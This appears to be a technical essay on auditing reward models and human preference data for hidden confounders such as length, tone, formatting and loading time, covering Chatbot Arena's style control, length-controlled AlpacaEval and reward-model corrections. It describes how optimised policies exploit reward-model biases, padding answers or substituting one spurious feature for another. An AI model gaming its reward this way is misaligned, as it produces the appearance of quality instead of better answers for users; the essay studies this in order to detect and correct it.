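# Auditing learned preferences for hidden confounders after a known bias has been corrected

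## How style gets mixed up with quality in preference data

Preference data show which of two responses to the same prompt a person or an AI judge preferred. Chatbot developers train on these data because it is very hard to write a rule for what makes a reply helpful, while most people can say which of two replies they like better. But people and AI judges tend to favour responses that are long, neatly formatted or confident in tone, and a model trained on their choices may learn those surface properties instead of quality. Developers often correct for one of these properties, usually length. It is harder than it looks to tell whether the correction has worked, because longer responses usually differ in other ways too.

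### From one vote to a score

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors send a prompt to two language models and vote for the reply they prefer. Suppose a visitor asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge than on the counter. Response A is three paragraphs long and explains, without hedging, that the starch in bread recrystallises faster at fridge temperatures. Response B is two sentences long and suggests that the cold air probably dries the bread out. The visitor votes for A, and the dataset gains one row containing the prompt, the two responses and the label "A". Response A is correct, but it is also longer and more confident, and the row doesn't record which of these properties decided the vote.

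A reward model is a model trained on many thousands of such rows to give any single response a score. Scores and votes are usually linked by the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability the formula assigns to the recorded votes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. The votes therefore cannot determine how good a response is in absolute terms.

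Preference labels don't record why one response was preferred to another. If winning responses have some property more often than losing ones, and the reward model can detect it, rewarding that property improves the model's fit to the data. Length is easier to detect in a text than sound chemistry. More generally, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, many different reward functions fit the same preference data, so a feature that adds nothing to quality can look just like one that does. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity.

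### From a score to an optimised policy

The language model that writes the responses is called the policy. Best-of-N selection leaves the policy as it is: the system draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, by searching for the version that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

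The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Lamparth and colleagues use this formula throughout their analysis.

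Both procedures can turn a small difference in score into a large change in behaviour. Suppose a reward model scores long responses 0.30 higher than short ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a long response would win about 57.5% of votes against a short one, which is a mild preference. Suppose too that half of the policy's drafts are long and that the drafts differ in no other way. Best-of-4 selection returns a long response unless all four drafts are short, so it does so about 94% of the time. Reinforcement learning with β = 1 makes 57.5% of the output long, the same share as in the votes. With β = 0.1, the share is about 95%.

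Eisenstein and colleagues observed this kind of amplification in trained systems. In a task where models summarised Reddit posts, the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, yet reinforcement learning doubled the length of the summaries. It also "dramatically amplified" a slight preference for copying from the source. In a separate assistant trained for helpfulness, lists appeared in about half of the outputs after training, although they appeared in only roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in its preference data. These experiments used reward models that are small by present standards, so the effect sizes may not apply to current systems. The list result still matters to auditors, because they could not have predicted it by comparing preferred and rejected responses in the preference data.

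### What makes a feature a confounder

People who carry cigarette lighters get lung cancer more often than people who don't, because they are more likely to smoke, and smoking causes lung cancer. Smoking is a confounder, meaning it is associated with the thing under study and also affects the outcome. An analyst who leaves it out will wrongly attribute the cancer to lighters. Comparing smokers who carry lighters with smokers who don't would make the apparent effect disappear.

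Statisticians and epidemiologists traditionally defined a confounder, roughly, as a variable associated with the exposure and, given the exposure, with the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, point out that adjusting for some variables that meet this definition introduces bias where there was none. They define confounding first. It is absent when, among cases alike on the variables held fixed, the outcome a case would have had under a given exposure is independent of the exposure it actually received. A confounder is then a member of a minimal set of variables, meaning that holding the whole set fixed removes confounding but holding any smaller part of it fixed does not. The definition assumes that these variables take their values before the exposure does, which fits smoking and lighters better than it fits a text, whose length, tone and accuracy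 are produced together.

The effect of length on a vote depends on how the visitor would have voted if response A had been shorter but otherwise unchanged. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) frame preference learning this way in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, with the prompt and the two responses as the treatment and the vote as the outcome. Their example of a confounder is the user's expertise. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, which draw jargon-heavy responses, and they are also more inclined to like such responses. An analyst who doesn't know which users are experts may conclude that people in general like jargon.

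Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reserve the word "confounder" for cases like this one, where the problem comes from who is voting. They treat correlated features of the text as a separate problem. For example, if professional topics nearly always come with a formal tone, the data have too few examples of one without the other to separate their effects. The practical consequence for an auditor is much the same, and a broader definition covers both problems. A confounder is a feature that correlates with the attribute under study and also affects preference, so that its influence is mistaken for the attribute's.

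### How length passes for quality, and tone for correctness

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 response pairs, one response in each pair is longer than the other. The voters care only about correctness. They pick a correct response over a wrong one 80% of the time, regardless of length, and choose at random when both are right or both are wrong.

| Which response is correct | Pairs | Longer response wins | Share |
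|---|---|---|---|
| Only the longer one | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| Both or neither | 350 | 175 | 50% |
| Only the shorter one | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 575 | 57.5% |

These voters have no preference for length, but the longer response still wins 57.5% of the time because it is the correct one more than twice as often as the shorter response. A reward model that detects length but not correctness would give long responses a bonus of 0.30, the same as in the example above. A policy optimised against it would then pad its answers without making them more correct.

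An auditor can control for length by keeping only pairs of equally long responses. Suppose there are 1,000 such pairs, each with one correct and one wrong response, and that voters judge by tone alone, choosing the more confident response 70% of the time.

| Which response sounds more confident | Pairs | Correct response wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 700 | 490 | 70% |
| The wrong one | 300 | 90 | 30% |
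| All pairs | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |

The correct response wins 58% of the time entirely because of tone, not length, though the result looks like a modest preference for the truth. Splitting the pairs by confidence reveals the confounder, just as splitting by correctness did before. But an auditor can only split by a feature that someone has measured. If the dataset does not record tone, then tone is a hidden feature, one that differs between the responses and affects preference but is missing from the analysis.

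Style and quality also overlap in real votes. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had an AI model mark which response in each of 10,000 Chatbot Arena pairs showed a given trait more strongly, and compared the marks with the human votes. Their measure runs from −1 to 1 and combines agreement beyond chance with the share of pairs to which the trait applies. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10. The marks for factual correctness also tended to agree with those for verbosity, formatting and confidence, as the invented tables assume. The strength of this pattern is uncertain. Findeis and colleagues warn that the annotating model's own biases may exaggerate these correlations, and the model agreed with human labels about which response was more factually correct only 64% of the time, where chance would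 give 50%.

Experiments on reward models provide evidence that tone affects scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, adding a short expression of doubt to an answer without changing the answer itself. All five gave higher scores to wrong answers stated flatly than to the same wrong answers with the doubt added. When the doubt preceded the correct answer, the models' accuracy at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones fell by 22.6% on average. Correctness cannot explain these differences because the answers stayed the same.

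### How large the known skew is

The most direct estimate for length comes from an earlier paper, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), which tested how well simple plain-language rules reproduce human votes. The rule of choosing the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of 5,115 votes from Chatbot Arena and 57.7% of 7,490 votes in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on value-laden and controversial topics with a diverse group of participants. Random guessing would match 50%. The rule applied to about 97% of the pairs in both datasets, so the skew is small for any one vote but present across nearly all pairs.

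The method limits what these figures can support in two ways. First, an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, applied the rule by judgement, without a word count. On AlpacaEval, a smaller dataset of 648 comparisons in which earlier researchers had reported a preference for longer responses, the same rule matched only 52.2%. Second, as Findeis and colleagues stress, the figures are correlations, so a rule can match votes even if no voter followed it. The first invented table produced 57.5% even though its voters were indifferent to length. The real voters probably did care about length, but we cannot tell from the percentages alone how much of the skew comes from a preference for length and how much from a preference for things that make responses longer.

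Features other than length also show a measurable skew. In the same tests, a rule favouring numbered lists matched 62.3% of votes in Chatbot Arena and 71.6% in PRISM where it applied, though it applied to fewer pairs (45.5% and 17.7%). A rule favouring a definitive stance without nuance matched 57.1% of Chatbot Arena votes where it applied, which was about one pair in nine, and 49.1% in PRISM. AI judges have much the same leanings as people, but somewhat stronger. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues measured the preference for verbosity on 10,000 pairs from the MultiPref dataset that experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo had all judged. It was 0.30 to 0.32 among the experts, 0.37 among the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo.

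Developers have known about length bias for years, but current reward models differ in how they treat length. Fein and colleagues lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to about 477 without changing the answers. An older reward model favoured the longer versions, but several newer ones scored them lower, sometimes ranking a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this may have introduced the opposite bias. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a reward model favours longer answers, even though that is the best-known bias.

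Regression can adjust for measured style features, as Chatbot Arena's researchers do for length and formatting. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang caution that unobserved confounders may remain. For instance, step-by-step reasoning can make a response both longer and better. After any such correction, an auditor still has to determine how much of the apparent preference for quality could be due to hidden features. The auditor also has to determine whether the optimised policy has stopped exploiting features that raise its score without improving its answers, or has moved from the corrected feature to another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

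## Stating the claim the audit is meant to test

An auditor who says a correction worked may be making any of three claims. The model claim is that one model writes better responses than another, apart from differences in style. The attribute claim is that a reward model scores responses on a named attribute, such as correctness, and not on the features that usually come with it. The correction claim is that the change improved the reward, so that a policy optimised against it gives better answers. Evidence for one of these claims may not settle the others.

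| | Model claim | Attribute claim | Correction claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One vote on two responses | One response to a prompt | One optimised policy |
| Cause | Which model wrote the response | Whether the response has the attribute | Whether the developer corrected the reward |
| Outcome | The vote | The reward score | True quality, and the level of other spurious features |
| Comparison wanted | The two models writing in the same style | The same response with and without the attribute | Policies optimised against the original and the corrected reward |

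On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, an AI judge compares each model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) made the claim about a model's quality more specific by asking what its win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. The answer supports a claim about quality apart from length, but not apart from tone, which can still vary.

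For the attribute claim, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity of interest as an average treatment effect:

effect = average of (score with the attribute − score of the same response without it)

Comparing the average scores of responses that have the attribute with those that lack it would not control for confounders. If the attribute is positive sentiment, for example, the negative responses may contain more typos, which could also affect their scores. Reber and colleagues add that removing an attribute from responses that have it may change the score by more, or less, than adding it to responses that lack it. An auditor worried about padding wants to measure the effect of adding length to short responses, because an optimised policy would make that change.

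The correction claim in the table adapts two measures from Lamparth and colleagues. One is the change in true quality at the optimised policy. The other is off-target drift, the change in the policy's average level of features that the correction did not target. Both describe what a policy does after optimisation, so scoring a fixed set of responses cannot measure them. Because the unit of analysis is a policy, a thousand answers from one training run are evidence about only that run.

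### Reading causes from recorded votes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar set out three assumptions under which averages of recorded votes show how people would vote if someone else chose the prompts and responses. The assumptions are sufficient rather than necessary, but all three are doubtful for ordinary preference data.

*Consistency* means that the recorded vote is the one this person would cast if assigned this prompt and these two responses. Screen position can complicate this: if voters lean towards the response on the left, swapping the two responses changes the treatment even though the texts stay the same. Consistency is even harder to establish for attributes than for whole texts. A response can become longer by repeating a sentence, adding an example or adding a caveat, and a voter may like one of these and dislike another. The effect of length therefore has no single value until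 the auditor specifies the kind of lengthening.

The assumption of *no unobserved confounders* concerns who votes. It fails when people write their own prompts and then judge the replies, as with the medical experts who ask about niche topics and also like jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a similar case with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some pairs are judged for helpfulness and others, with very different prompts, for harmlessness. They used a version with synthetic labels for the missing judgements and varied how often a voter's aim matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched, as in the original data, all three of their reward models scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched cases. These models had the voter's aim as an input, but real logs seldom include it, so Kobalczyk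 and van der Schaar suggest asking users for their reasons or inferring their aims from context.

Each vote compares two responses to the same prompt, so a voter's tendency to score generously cancels out. An expert's taste for jargon still affects the vote because it adds more to the score of the response with more jargon.

*Overlap*, also called positivity, means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. No text dataset comes close, since most possible responses never occur. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore ask for overlap in features instead. Every combination of the relevant features must occur, and those features must capture everything about the text that affects preference. Even this is hard to meet. For example, complete answers usually need elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare.

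An experiment with UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on several qualities, shows how weak overlap can reduce accuracy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated preferences from truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. The correlation is 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole. As they raised it from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs like the training pairs fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the correlation was negative fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. An auditor who checked only ordinary held-out data would have missed most of that drop.

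### Confounder, mediator or part of quality

Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval both adjust for length by regression, but their researchers describe length differently. Li and colleagues call it a confounder and concede that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". Dubois and colleagues call it an undesirable mediator, though they sometimes use "confounder" too. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines a mediator as a variable on the causal path between an exposure and an outcome. Here the choice of model affects response length, which affects the vote.

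For the model claim, length is better described as a mediator. Chatbot Arena chooses which models answer and hides their names, so a visitor's tastes can have little influence on the choice. Length can't influence it either, because a response has no length until a model writes it. The raw win rate is therefore a reasonable estimate of the model's total effect on the votes of the site's users, including the effect of its style. Adjusting for length changes the quantity being estimated to the *controlled direct effect*, which is the effect of switching models while holding length fixed. If one model's advantage grows with length, this effect also depends on the length at which the auditor compares the models.

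Estimating a controlled direct effect requires stronger assumptions than estimating a total effect. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, lists two assumptions. There must be no unadjusted confounding between the exposure and the outcome, or between the mediator and the outcome. Assigning models at random prevents confounding between model and vote, but not between length and vote. Step-by-step reasoning, the example Li and colleagues give, confounds length with the vote because it makes a response both longer and better. An auditor who adjusts for length therefore has to account for hidden features like this one, which do not confound the raw win rate.

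The role of length in the attribute claim depends on how the responses came to differ. Suppose a reward model scores responses that explain their answer 0.7 higher on average than responses that don't, but 0.5 higher among responses of equal length.

| Why the explained responses are longer | Role of length | Effect of explaining |
|---|---|---|
| They come mostly from a wordier model | Confounder | 0.5 |
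| Explaining takes words, and the reward model favours words as such | Mediator | 0.7 in total, 0.5 apart from length |
| The extra words hold information that readers want | Part of quality | 0.7 |

These readings assume that no other feature interferes. The scores are identical in every row, so an auditor cannot use a regression on them to tell which reading is right and has to know how the responses were produced. In the top row, failing to adjust overstates the effect. In the middle row, both figures are correct answers to different questions, and an auditor looking for exploitable bias would report both. In the bottom row, adjusting removes 0.2 of real value.

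The epidemiology paper *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) recommends, as a rule of thumb, controlling for every variable that causes the exposure, the outcome or both, except known instrumental variables (roughly, those that affect the outcome only through the exposure). The rule suits variables settled before the exposure, such as the topic of the prompt or the user's expertise, but not length when the extra length results from explaining. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, give similar advice for experiments on text. They argue that the tone of a negative campaign advertisement follows from its being negative, so tone is part of the treatment and researchers should not adjust for it.

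There is some evidence that AI judges favor longer responses mostly because they contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, assume that a judge's view of quality has two parts. *Desirability* covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the response, which rises with word count. They measure it by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the prompt). In their main tests, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the responses. Responses made of three copies of the same text lost to ordinary responses more often than they won, and so did responses filled with broad, unrelated detail. Asking for comprehensive answers raised the win rate, and asking for brief ones lowered it.

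These tests are evidence against a simple preference for longer responses, but they don't rule out a weaker one. Hu and colleagues attribute the tripled responses' losses to reduced consistency, which could hide a modest bonus for length. Asking for comprehensive answers may also have changed more than the amount of information in them.

Hu and colleagues then propose comparing each response with a reference answer in the same length range. This suits an auditor who wants to know which model uses a given length better, but it is less useful for judging which response serves the reader, because a longer answer may help by containing more. In one of their tests, asking GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70%. Whether that 20-point gain counts as quality or as exploited bias depends on the role the auditor has given to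 length.

Corrections to reward models face the same ambiguity. Lamparth and colleagues describe length as contributing to true quality directly, through comprehensiveness, and also through its links with hedging and sycophancy. Most existing corrections estimate how strongly the score correlates with length and subtract that amount. This removes an association rather than a controlled direct effect, and it can also remove the useful part of length.

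### Randomising texts does not randomise an attribute

Random assignment solves only part of the problem, because it makes the readers comparable but not the texts they read. Fong and Grimmer study *latent treatments*, attributes of a text that a researcher can change only by changing the text itself. They imagine an experiment that randomly assigns campaign advertisements to people to learn whether negative advertisements reduce turnout. A quarter of the negative advertisements discuss policy, compared with two-thirds of the others, and policy content raises turnout. In this example, negativity itself lowers turnout by 8 percentage points, but the difference in average turnout between the two groups is 10.7 points because it includes part of the effect of policy content.

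A researcher who reads such a difference as the effect of one attribute has to assume that the unmeasured features are independent of the attribute or don't affect the outcome. Fong and Grimmer reviewed text-based experiments published in two leading political science journals from 2015 to 2019, and judged that in about two-thirds of the 29 survey experiments another feature might account for the apparent effect. Texts generated by a language model can have the same problem. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) built a system that generates such texts and found significant bias in simple estimates, because the text mixes the treatment with other influences.

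Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to write many versions of each treatment. In an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they used 100 versions of an argument about past US commitments. This let them check an objection that references to dates had swayed readers. Adjusting for dates changed the estimated effect from 5.23 to 4.74 points on a 100-point scale, and from 2.68 to 2.54 in a repeat of the experiment. Auditors of old preference data can also measure features of the text after the votes are in. But the text does not contain the voter's aims and expertise, so if nobody recorded them at the time, auditors cannot recover them by rereading the responses.

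### When to experiment and when to bound

An auditor can test a reward model directly by scoring a response with and without an attribute. Because one model gives both scores, differences between voters cannot affect the comparison. The rewrite may still have changed something besides the attribute, which is the latent-treatment problem. To test the correction claim, the auditor optimises policies against the original and the corrected reward under the same conditions and compares what they write.

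For human preferences, new randomised votes are the nearest equivalent, but they cost money and cover fewer cases than existing logs. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) examines how to combine the two when users choose their own model. A user who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate it highly, so the logged ratings reflect the user as well as the model. The method supplements the logs with a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a replay of every model on saved prompts. The experiment shows how people rate a given output for a given prompt, and the replay shows which outputs each model would produce. Averaging the ratings over those outputs gives the model's value.

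Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the replay are enough for this. The logs only reduce estimation error, so an auditor with millions of confounded votes would still need some randomised ones to make the comparison valid. None of the six estimation methods they compared was best throughout. The proof assumes that a user's hidden traits do not affect the output once the prompt and model are fixed, which generally fails in conversations of several turns. It also assumes that the replayed outputs fall within the range that people rated in the experiment. The result concerns whole outputs, including their style. Adapting it to a single attribute would bring back the assumption that Fong and Grimmer identify.

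Often the auditor has only past votes and can't show the same visitors a shorter version of the response they chose. New voters may differ from the old ones. Li and colleagues planned randomised trials of length and formatting, but when Arena later extended its adjustments to sentiment, it still called the analysis observational. With observational data, an auditor can adjust for measured features, then calculate how strong the hidden ones would have to be to overturn the conclusion.

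## Correcting for the style features that can be measured

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry regression to its votes, and the simplest way to adjust the ranking for style is to add style features to that regression. Li and colleagues did this in *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024 by LMSYS, the organisation that ran the site at the time. They call the method style control.

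### Style control on Arena

The ordinary regression gives each model one number, its strength, and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds a term for each of four features:

P(left response wins) = logistic(left strength − right strength + a × length + b × headers + c × lists + d × bold text)

Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Each feature enters as the difference between the two responses divided by their sum, so the same difference in length counts for more when the responses are short. A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) gives a ratio of 0.33 between responses of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between responses of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalises the ratios so that the coefficients a to d are comparable.

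The regression can separate the effect of length from the strength of the models because voters compare the same two models many times, and the difference in length varies from vote to vote. If longer responses tend to win whichever model wrote them, the length coefficient rises and the estimated strengths of wordy models fall. A model's strength then estimates how well it would do against a rival whose responses had the same length and formatting.

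| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual with this kind of normalisation, a response one standard deviation longer than an otherwise matched rival wins about 56% of votes. If it instead has one standard deviation more lists, it wins about 51%.

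The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists arose because responses with more lists are also longer. The length coefficient of 0.249 likewise includes the effects of anything correlated with length but missing from the regression, such as step-by-step reasoning, so it does not measure what would happen if a model only added words.

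The choice of features also changed the ranking. The table gives some of the positions that LMSYS reported, with ties allowed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |

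Gemini 1.5 Pro rises two places when the regression controls for length, falls three when it controls for formatting, and keeps its original rank when it controls for both. An auditor who controlled only for length would have concluded that voters underrated the model because of its style.

LMSYS took the idea from earlier work, including the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval that Dubois and colleagues published in April 2024. That version predicts the AI judge's preference from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length, then sets the length difference to zero and recomputes the win rate. The length term flattens out for large differences, on the assumption that the thousandth extra word matters less than the tenth. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. This was good evidence at the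 time that the correction helped, though the comparison used Arena's uncorrected votes, which have their own length skew.

The corrected win rate still depended somewhat on verbosity. When Dubois and colleagues told one version of GPT-4 either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, and its corrected win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. Some of the remaining gap may reflect quality, since a more detailed answer can be better. Dubois and colleagues also slightly penalised large length coefficients to stop developers from manipulating the correction. Without the penalty, a developer could truncate a model's answers to questions it handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the poor results to length and discount them.

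### Adding tone, position and waiting time

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emoji and tone. They counted the emoji in each response and used an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort the responses into five classes by tone. They then fitted the regression with all the features and again with only emoji and tone.

| Feature | All features | Emoji and tone only |
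|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold text | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Length is still by far the largest influence. Voters like a cheerful tone and dislike a neutral one, but controlling for length and formatting shrinks both effects by a third or more. The coefficient for a very negative tone is close to zero, yet very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues think these are mostly cases where the user requested a negative tone, with prompts such as "Roast me". A single coefficient for each tone averages over such prompts and the many others where an insult would lose the vote.

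With the full set of controls, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental dropped in the ranking and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had tuned Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental to please voters. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The model's drop fits the idea that this tuning worked partly through style, but does not prove it, because the published coefficients describe Arena's votes as a whole and not what Meta's training rewarded.

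Rankings changed when LMSYS controlled for length, again when it added formatting, and again when it added tone, so each earlier ranking still reflected some influence of style. The small coefficients for tone do not show that little influence remains, because Arena's researchers chose features that are easy to count or label, and these may not be the ones that matter most. An auditor also cannot predict which models a missing feature favours, as the movements of Gemini 1.5 Pro show. Even stable rankings would not rule out remaining bias, because a feature that all the leading models share can sway votes against weaker models without changing the order at the top.

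A shift in the rankings also does not prove that the new feature was a bias. Adding factual correctness to the regression would shift the rankings too, and nobody would want to control for that. Chen and colleagues warn that positive tone may correlate with better answers for reasons they did not measure.

Arena now publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents, but not for code, images or video, according to its description of its public dataset. Chen and colleagues had planned to add tone to every category, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which starts in July 2025, lists no such change up to late October 2026. An auditor who uses the style-controlled ranking should not assume that it adjusts for tone. An auditor can also refit the regression with additional features, because the code is public and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* package accepts them.

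The most recent additions to the regression concern the circumstances of the vote. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. It found that these votes tended to favour the response on the left, and models made by the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns. In May it added a term for each. Arena had also found in August 2025 that style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat, and it made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while it investigated. Coefficients from one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

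Waiting time is another influence that does not appear in the text of a response. SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard run by the data company Scale AI, displays both responses as the models generate them, so voters can see which is slower. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) adds the difference in loading time to the regression, alongside length and formatting. Voters preferred the slower response. Scale AI suggests that they take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that unobserved confounders could also explain the pattern.

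Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, from 2nd place to 7th. It came 3rd when the regression also controlled for length and formatting. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is quick but wordy, rose from 5th to 3rd with the control for loading time alone and fell to 8th with all three controls. Whether to control for loading time depends on why the model is slow. Extra reasoning takes time but can improve the answer, and Scale AI found that thinking versions did better on harder prompts. An auditor who has only the saved responses can't examine any of this, because the responses don't record loading time.

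### Correcting a reward model for one feature

Style control changes a ranking, whereas a correction to a reward model changes what a policy learns to write, so mistakes in the correction can grow during optimisation. Most published corrections deal with length, and they intervene at different points.

A *length penalty* subtracts a fixed amount for each token or character:

corrected score = score − α × length

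With α at 0.001 per character, a common setting, 500 extra characters lower the score by half a point. But α is hard to choose. *ODIN* (2024) points out that the penalty needed to cancel the correlation between score and length depends on how the two vary together, which keeps changing as the policy's responses change. A value that suits the starting model may therefore be wrong by the end of training.

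*ODIN* builds the correction into the reward model, which has two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two is trained to predict the votes, while an extra training term pushes the length head to correlate with length and the quality head not to. The developer then discards the length head and optimises the policy against the quality head alone. In the paper's experiments, this nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length and worked better than a length penalty. *ODIN* also notes that perfect decorrelation is hard to achieve, because the model trains on small batches and later has to score responses unlike those it trained on.

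A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and adjust its scores afterwards. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) plot score against length for a large set of responses, fit a smooth curve by local regression (a series of straight-line fits, each giving most weight to nearby points), and subtract the curve's value from each score. This raised the average result of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. The gains were largest for strongly biased models.

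The method assumes that longer and shorter responses are equally good on average. If longer responses are better on average, subtracting the curve removes some of the reward for quality. In the first invented table, the longer response was the only correct one in 45% of pairs and the shorter one in 20%. A reward model that ignores length and scores correct responses 1.39 higher than wrong ones will score the longer responses 0.35 higher on average. The correction subtracts this 0.35 even though the model had no length bias. When two responses are equally correct, the corrected model therefore predicts that the shorter one will win 59% of votes.

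Fein and colleagues intervene inside the reward model. They take the concise and wordy solutions from their mathematics test, record the model's internal activations at the end of each, and subtract the average for the concise versions from the average for the wordy ones. They call this difference a linear probe, and it gives a direction in activation space that represents verbosity. Before the model computes a score, they remove the part of the activation along this direction. They don't need to know how the score depends on length, but they do assume that the model represents verbosity roughly as a single direction.

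The effect depends on the model. For an older reward model that favoured long responses, the correlation between score and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For a newer one that penalised wordiness in the mathematics test, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. Fein and colleagues expected this rise, since removing a penalty on wordiness should raise the scores of longer responses, so a correlation that moves away from zero does not by itself show that the correction failed. The average accuracy of their five models on that benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, and in best-of-N selection the probe did better than the fitted curve.

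The last approach changes the training data. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) create pairs of responses with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content, and train the reward model on both. They report less length bias in the scores and more concise responses from the policy. This approach comes closest to an experiment on length, but it assumes that rewriting a response to change its length changes nothing else. Fong and Grimmer describe this problem for all texts used as treatments.

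### What a correction misses and what it destroys

A correction can leave part of the bias it targets in place, for example because it assumes the wrong shape for the relationship between the feature and the reward. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that earlier methods typically either leave the form of the length bias unspecified or assume that reward rises linearly with length. The paper instead trains a small additional model to learn the shape of the relationship.

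To see why the shape matters, suppose that responses of 100, 300 and 500 words are equally common, and that a reward model gives each of the two longer lengths a bonus of 1 point over the shortest.

| Length | Bonus | Straight-line correction | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 300 words | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 500 words | 1 | 1.17 | −0.17 |

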